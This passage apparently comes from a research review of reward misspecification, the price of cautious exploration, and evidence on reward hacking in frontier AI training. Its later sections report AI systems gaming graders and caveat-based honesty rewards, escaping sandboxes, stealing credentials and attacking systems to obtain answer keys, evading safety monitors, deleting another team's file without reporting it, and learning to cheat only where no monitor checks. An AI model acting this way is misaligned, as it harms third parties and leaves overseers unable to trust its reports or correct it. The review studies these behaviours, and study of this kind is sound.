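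One alternative learned a correction from comparisons with the reference policy, as PBRR does, but kept the new policy close to the reference. Even when it fitted the correction as PBRR did, it used comparisons less efficiently in every setting except traffic. This is the study's most direct evidence that a limit can hide errors. However, the limit also applied to the policies the researchers scored, so it may have lowered the scores without hiding any errors. Training the same kind of policy on both corrected rewards would have separated the two effects.

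Letting a policy exploit the proxy freely was not enough to expose the proxy's errors. In the watering task, the proxy also rewards the robot for visiting a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. Another method compared only runs of the current policy. The robot headed for the sprinkler in every run, and the simulated judges preferred runs that passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward along that route, and the robot never tried the tomatoes elsewhere. PBRR provided the missing contrast by comparing the policy's runs with those of a reference policy, and even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual one.

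Wider exploration did not reliably help either. The researchers gave a standard preference-learning method incentives to visit unfamiliar states or states with uncertain rewards. PBRR still did better early on than these versions in every setting except traffic, where one of them equalled it. The researchers suspect that such exploration wastes comparisons when most unfamiliar behaviour is bad. In the insulin task, for example, comparing two harmful treatments reveals little about what a good one looks like.

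PBRR did not remove every error. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than in the repair rounds, performance stayed steady or improved on the traffic and pandemic control tasks but eventually fell on the insulin task. The comparisons had probably covered only behaviour that the shorter repair runs could reach.

### Greedy policies that explore by accident

Some systems get enough variety without deliberate exploration. In *RIE-Greedy*, Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2025) tested a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, in simulations based on about 200,000 marketing emails. They found that it did well because the usual way of training its prediction model introduced some randomness.

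The model was a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. To avoid overfitting, training stopped adding trees when predictions no longer improved on a randomly chosen part of the data that had been set aside. Because the split is random, two models trained on the same records can have different numbers of trees and favour different actions.

Li and colleagues analyse this for two actions and no information about users. The developer splits the records in half, and the model keeps the difference between the actions only if both halves agree on which is better. Otherwise it predicts the same reward for both, and the policy picks at random. Suppose each action has been tried 100 times, and one succeeded 60 times and the other 50. The standard error of the difference in success rates is 7 percentage points, so the halves disagree about 15% of the time, and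 the policy picks the apparently worse action about 7.7% of the time. With 400 trials each and the same success rates, it picks that action 0.2% of the time. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method that picks each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, behaves almost identically.

The good results depended on several conditions. The simulated system began with 1,000 random offers and retrained its model after every 100 more. In the full simulation, it had 113 pieces of information about each user, so it sent a wide variety of offers anyway, and even a greedy policy without early stopping did about as well as methods that explored deliberately. With only two pieces of information per user, that policy did poorly. Early stopping helped a great deal in that case, but carefully tuned exploration did better still. When users' preferences changed partway through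 the full simulation, early stopping helped the policy adapt, and extra exploration added little or nothing.

The greedy policy was therefore still exploring, so its success is not evidence that a policy confined to familiar actions would expose its mistakes. The simulation also used the same reward to train the policy and to measure its success, so it could not show whether accidental exploration exposes a flawed proxy.

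### Better choices, worse data

Vangara and Egg (2025), in *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing*, describe a policy that explored on live traffic and produced worse training data as it improved. Their employer, Adyen, can adjust how it submits a payment to raise the chance that the bank approves it. It typically has two to 15 options, with a median of four. The existing policy chose at random for a small share of payments and otherwise used the option with the highest predicted approval rate.

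The new policy chose its trials more selectively. It used each lower-rated option with probability

1 / (m + γ × gap),

where m is the number of options, the gap is the difference in predicted approval rate from the top option, and a higher γ means less exploration. With four options and γ at 10,000, the policy uses an option rated one percentage point lower about 1% of the time, and one rated ten points lower about 0.1% of the time.

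In a live test, the best version raised approvals by 0.1%, or an estimated 9 million payments a year. But a next-generation model trained on the new policy's data did 0.2% worse than one trained on the old policy's data.

Vangara and Egg mainly blame a shortage of failures, because a model needs failures to learn which options are bad. The share of approved payments in the training data rose from 87.4% under the old policy to 93.5% under the new one. However, a policy that raises approvals by 0.1% cannot alone cause a rise of six percentage points across all payments. The figures may cover only part of the traffic, or the mix of payments may have differed. Uneven coverage could also be to blame for the problem, because the old policy's random trials included every option for every kind of payment.

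Even the most cautious version of the new policy explored more than an old-style policy that chose at random 1% of the time, using something other than the top option in 1.2% of payments compared with 0.7%. But the new policy rarely tried options with low predictions, so there was little chance of discovering that a low prediction was wrong. A company could guard against this by also making a small share of choices purely at random.

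### The price of caution

On real users, a company may also need to limit its losses while it explores. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, calculated what this costs when a company has one baseline action with average reward μ and K new actions to try. As in the conservative rule described earlier, α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company may lose. Over n rounds, their algorithm's regret is at most roughly proportional to

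√(nKL) + KL/(αμ),

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the extra cost of caution.

A rough calculation shows where the second term comes from. Each baseline round adds αμ to the reserve that trials draw on. If a new action is worse than the best one by Δ, the company needs about L/Δ² trials to detect this, and those trials use up to about L/Δ of the reserve. Building up that amount takes about L/(Δαμ) baseline rounds. If the baseline is also worse than the best action by Δ, each of those rounds loses Δ, so the total loss is about L/(αμ) per new action.

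Halving α doubles the reward lost to caution. Ignoring constants, this loss exceeds the ordinary loss from learning until n reaches about KL/(αμ)², so halving α also quadruples that period. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a worst-case loss proportional to K/(αμ), even if the company enforces the rule only in the last round.

For systems that use information about each user, the bound that Garcelon and colleagues proved grows faster, as 1/(αμ)². *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) shows that caution sacrifices less reward when the baseline is close to optimal, because the company then loses little by using the baseline.

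The bound on regret is much lower if the company alternates between saving and exploring than if it does all its saving first. Alternating adds a separate term to the bound, whereas using only the baseline until the company has saved enough to cover all its later exploration multiplies the bound by about 1/(αμ). With a baseline success rate of 10% and α at 0.05, that factor is 200.

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) show in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that returning to the baseline can also stop a system from learning if it offers users two options and records only which one they prefer. When both options are the baseline, the user's choice is random and provides no information. Their algorithm instead pairs the baseline with the promising option that would reveal the most. The loss from caution then does not grow with the number of rounds. But the safety rule counts only the better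 option in each pair, so users may still see a poor one alongside it.

### Widening the limit in steps

A compromise is to let the policy explore a little, collect new comparisons on its outputs, and then loosen the limit, so that the policy can move further after each batch.

Take the error that starts at one output in a million. Suppose each round can make any output at most ten times as likely as in the round before, and people judge 10,000 outputs per round. The results below assume that the policy moves towards the error as fast as the limit allows.

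| Round | Share of outputs with the error | Expected examples among those judged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |

People will almost certainly have seen the error by the end of the third round, when it still affects only one output in a thousand. If the limit had stayed at ten times the base policy's probability, they would have a 74% chance of seeing no examples of it in three rounds.

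The number of judgements should determine how fast the limit widens. If labellers find no example of a fault among 10,000 outputs, its true rate could still be about three in 10,000, and another tenfold widening of the limit could raise that to three in 1,000. This calculation assumes that labellers recognise the fault and that the limit caps probability ratios rather than KL divergence.

Experiments give the middle course mixed support. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, fresh comparisons helped even when their number stayed the same, but continuing from the previous round's policy worked worse than restarting from the base policy. For the methods that limited divergence, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried measuring it from the previous round's policy and found no substantial improvement. Neither experiment widened the limit based on the new labels.

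### A test at equal labelling cost

A direct test would start four groups from the same base policy and reward model and give each the same total number of human comparisons.

| Group | Limit while collecting comparisons | Outputs that people compare |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one batch | Fixed | The base policy's, all at the start |
| Fixed, several batches | Fixed | The current policy's, in each round |
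| Widening | Wider after each satisfactory batch | The current policy's, in each round |
| Free | None, in a sandbox | The current policy's, in each round |

Once a group had used its comparisons, the researchers would train a new policy from the base policy, using that group's final reward model. They would try the same set of limits for every group and use some of each group's comparisons to choose among them. This would separate what each group learned about the reward from the effect of limiting its policy during collection. Judges who had supplied none of the comparisons would then assess the new policies. The researchers could also plant faults of known rarity in the starting reward model and count how many each group corrected.

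If the widening group did better than the group with a fixed limit and several batches, the fixed limit must have kept important reward errors hidden. If the two did equally well, fresh labels alone would be enough. If the free group did best, that would favour exploring without limits in a sandbox and limiting only the released policy. For a system that can learn only from real users, the researchers would have to leave out the free group and subtract the losses during data collection from each group's final gain.

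## Does the damage grow as AI systems become more capable?

Developers choose divergence budgets and test reward models using their current systems. If a stronger policy does more harm with the same flawed proxy, they will have to repeat this work for every new model, and results from the last one may mislead them. Marklund and colleagues' information bound concerns agents that can reach very unusual outcomes, but it does not show how close real systems are to having that ability. Early experiments on whether the damage grows with capability seemed to give conflicting results.

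### Sudden drops in simulated worlds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: steering self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained policies of many sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

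With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the policy grew. In four of those five cases, it fell suddenly at a particular size, where the policy also began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions.

One of these was a traffic task in which the proxy was average speed and the true objective was a short average journey time. Cars controlled by the larger policies blocked the slip road, as in *Correlated Proxies*, whereas those controlled by small policies merged and slightly slowed the other cars.

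In an invented example, a policy is rewarded for the average speed of 20 cars, of which 19 are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and cover a kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stays put, the other 19 travel at 22 metres per second, and the average speed of all 20 rises to 20.9. But if the waiting car's journey takes ten minutes, the average journey time rises from 50 seconds to about 73. A policy probably gains little from slowing the car without stopping it, so the true reward drops all at once when the policy is able to learn to stop it completely.

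Kinds of capability other than size also mattered. Finer control over the cars' acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training raised the true reward at first and then reduced it.

But greater capability did not always do harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the actual game, although some exploited a bug that let the plane sit still at the start.

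Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a small, trusted policy. In one traffic task, a detector based on the average difference gave a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one 89% of the time. In the epidemic task, it did so only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Each test included only about a dozen policies, but the results suggest that distance from a trusted policy is an unreliable warning sign.

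### Why policy size mattered less for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, by contrast, found that a policy with five times as many parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things.

Pan and colleagues compared policies after training, with no limit on how far each one had moved, whereas the language-model experiment compared policies at equal distances from their starting points. A larger policy might do no more damage per nat than a smaller one and still end up worse if nothing stops it from moving further.

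The policies also started with different abilities. In the simulated worlds they began with no skills, so size determined what they could learn to do. Both language models could already write most kinds of reply, including the odd ones that the reward model scored too highly. Writing a muddled sentence about a tornado takes less skill than blocking a slip road at the right moment.

Size may therefore matter a great deal when an error takes skill to exploit, but little when any policy can stumble on it. Neither experiment tests this directly, and a fivefold difference in size is small compared with the range Pan and colleagues covered. If this explanation is right, the 2022 result is not very reassuring about current coding agents, which are often skilled enough to alter the tests that score them.

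### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

Much of the recent evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own training. Developers train agents in many environments, each with a task, the tools for doing it and a way of scoring the result. A flaw in the scoring makes the environment hackable.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an episode in February 2026, during the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had learned to write notes to "the reviewer" in environments that mentioned one, and began doing so in its code comments and replies even on tasks that didn't. It also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model from before it had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

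The company could do this because it noticed the problem within days. In an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic did not detect a tendency to reward hack until late in training. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the company's account, observes that such habits have so far developed gradually during training, which gives developers time to go back. Its author worries that this may stop being true without warning. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found are some reason for concern, but they occurred between policies of different sizes, not necessarily during the training of any one policy.

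By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings.

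This is good evidence that reward hacking persists in frontier training, but it does not isolate the effect of capability, because Anthropic's supply of environments and its ability to detect cheating grew as its models became more capable.

### A model trained to exploit flawed environments

To find out what happens without such checks, Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They then tested the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, in simulated scenarios where another language model generated the results of its actions.

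The cheating spread well beyond the tasks where the model had learned it. In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in the same tests. According to the commentary, Hacker-Opus's cheating rate rose from 37% to 97% when a task was impossible.

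Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when no grader was visible and it had no opportunity to gain reward by misbehaving. Its score on an automated alignment audit improved slightly, falling from 4.34 to 4.20. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. But *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites a November 2025 study that linked reward hacking to research sabotage, so the wider effects seem to vary with the training.

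Comparing the model before and after training gives strong evidence that the flawed environments caused the change. The comparison is less informative about normal training runs, because all 80 environments were hackable. Hacker-Opus may also have treated some scenarios as fiction. The experiment used only one size of model, so it cannot show whether a weaker model would have changed as much.

The danger extends beyond simulations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined a real attack on the company Hugging Face, and that the attack grew out of attempts to fool an automated scorer. A weaker model would have been less able to carry out a long attack.

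The expected harm from reward hacking is the number of cases multiplied by the average harm per case, and one can fall while the other rises. If a new model cheats a tenth as often as its predecessor but does 50 times as much harm each time, the expected harm rises fivefold. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model the best-aligned it had released, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

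### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

Hacker-Opus learned from environments chosen for their flaws. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary capability training instead. This joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, measured reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards.

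Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can hack rewards by skipping difficult software tests out of habit, without considering a grader, while a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 when a stray block of text suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

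Reading a model's written reasoning is an unreliable way to measure this, because a model can act on a belief without stating it. Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs instead. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python language, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the documents implied the reverse. The measure is

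grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second.

For example, if the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A single copy would not be enough, since it might use more comprehensions because its documents mentioned them often or because it inferred that users wanted them too.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero. In two tests of honesty, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise or falsifying a report. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had a much larger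 effect on this choice in the late version than in the early one.

Two further experiments support the measure. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, the average gap was 86 points, against 33 in the original. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please a user, one a grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gap always corresponded to the authority the model had been trained to please.

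The o3 result comes from one run and is evidence about more training, not larger models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training was different, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seeking.

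Varied training may be part of the reason. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Training on many kinds of task favours working out what the grader rewards, which can help in almost all of them, over tricks that work in only one. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. This would link reward-seeking to the training of general-purpose agents, though a toy model cannot show how much variety is enough in practice.

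### Cheating rates in December 2026

The latest comparison of AI models does not show a simple increase in reward hacking with capability. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

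| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

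Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. This suggests that a developer's methods can outweigh any general effect of capability. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view in its cybersecurity evaluations. It said that cheating depends substantially on training techniques, "and not just raw capability," according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

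Comparing models from different companies cannot isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train models of several sizes from one developer in the same way and measure cheating in each.

A low average can also hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. Automated monitors may also miss cases, so the UK AI Security Institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

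### Better aims or better adaptation to tests

Detected cheating may fall because the model has become less inclined to cheat. It may also fall because the model has learned which kinds of cheating people detect, or when someone is likely to be checking. In that case, the model could score well on a test and still cheat elsewhere.

Training against a monitor can produce this result. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs, and the monitor detects half of those cases, which the developer penalises. If the model stops half of the detectable cheating and replaces the rest with cheating that the monitor misses, the detected rate falls from 10% to zero, but the actual rate falls only from 20% to 15%.

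Hu, Ward and colleagues propose using a monitor to detect cheating and confining what the model learns from that cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. This also prevented some kinds of cheating that the monitor could not recognise, but only in small models with simple monitors.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train on them directly, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Hacker-Opus shows how badly a general audit can miss a problem that appears only when the model has a grader to satisfy. Gray Swan's scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat, so its low figures are more informative than a good score on an ordinary audit.

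Circumstances outside the test can also change how often agents cheat, without any attempt to deceive. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Among teammates who saw the cheat, 94% also cheated if the shared record showed that it had been accepted, and 34% still did after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

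The effect carried over to new problems, where agents had no shared record to copy. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team.

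Combining Gray Swan's scenarios with the contrastive method would help show whether a model has better aims or has only adapted to the tests. Researchers would make two copies of a low-scoring model, one that believed graders reward honest failure and one that believed they reward finishing the task by any means. If both copies rarely cheated, that would be good evidence that the model's restraint did not depend on the grader. If only the first copy behaved well, the original low score would mostly reflect what the model expected graders to reward. This design would also avoid relying on the same kind of user approval in testing as in training, which was part of the reason tests of GPT-4o failed in 2025.

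### Measuring the pressure behind a trait

Tests of a finished model show which traits it has, but not why training produced those traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework aims to let researchers use measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The researchers checked it against several models and training set-ups.

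The covariance formula behind Goldilocks' law gives a simple idea of what such a measurement can involve. Suppose a trait, such as looking for a way to fool the scorer, appears in a share p of the model's attempts. One round of training with a KL penalty of strength λ changes that share by roughly

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it) / λ.

Someone who can recognise the trait can measure every quantity in this formula from the training log. In this example, a trait starts in 2% of attempts and earns 0.1 more reward, λ is 1, and each round starts from the policy that the last one produced. If nothing else affects the reward, the trait spreads as follows.

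| Rounds of training | Share of attempts with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 30 | 29% |
| 40 | 53% |
| 50 | 75% |

The pressure is the same throughout, but the share rises by 3 percentage points in the first ten rounds and by 24 between rounds 30 and 40. A developer who tracked only the trait's frequency might take this for a sudden change, but measuring the difference in reward could have let them predict the rise while the trait was still rare.

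Suppose looking for a shortcut gains 0.2 of reward in a flawed environment but loses 0.01 in a sound one, where the effort is wasted. The next table splits the pressure by environment to show where it comes from. It compares a model that always looks for a shortcut with one that can tell which environments are flawed and looks only there. A positive figure means training makes the trait more common.

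| Share of environments with a flaw | Average reward gain from always looking | Average reward gain from looking only where it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.011 | +0.020 |
| 5% | +0.0005 | +0.010 |
| 4% | −0.0016 | +0.008 |
| 1% | −0.0079 | +0.002 |

When 10% of environments are flawed, training favours a habit of trying to cheat everywhere, even though it is useless in the other 90%. Once the developer repairs most of the flaws, training discourages that habit. But training still rewards selective cheating until the developer has repaired every flaw, and a more capable model is likely to be better at spotting the flaws that remain.

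One argument in the discussion accompanying *Anthropic has some alignment problems* is that developers need not repair every environment. They could instead catch and punish most attempts at cheating, and keep changing their checks so that a model cannot learn where cheating is safe. In the example, they would have to raise the expected penalty in flawed environments above 0.2. A reply in the same discussion is that a model trained this way may have learned just to avoid cheating when it expects to be caught. Such a model could behave well throughout training and still cheat after release if it found tasks that nobody was checking.
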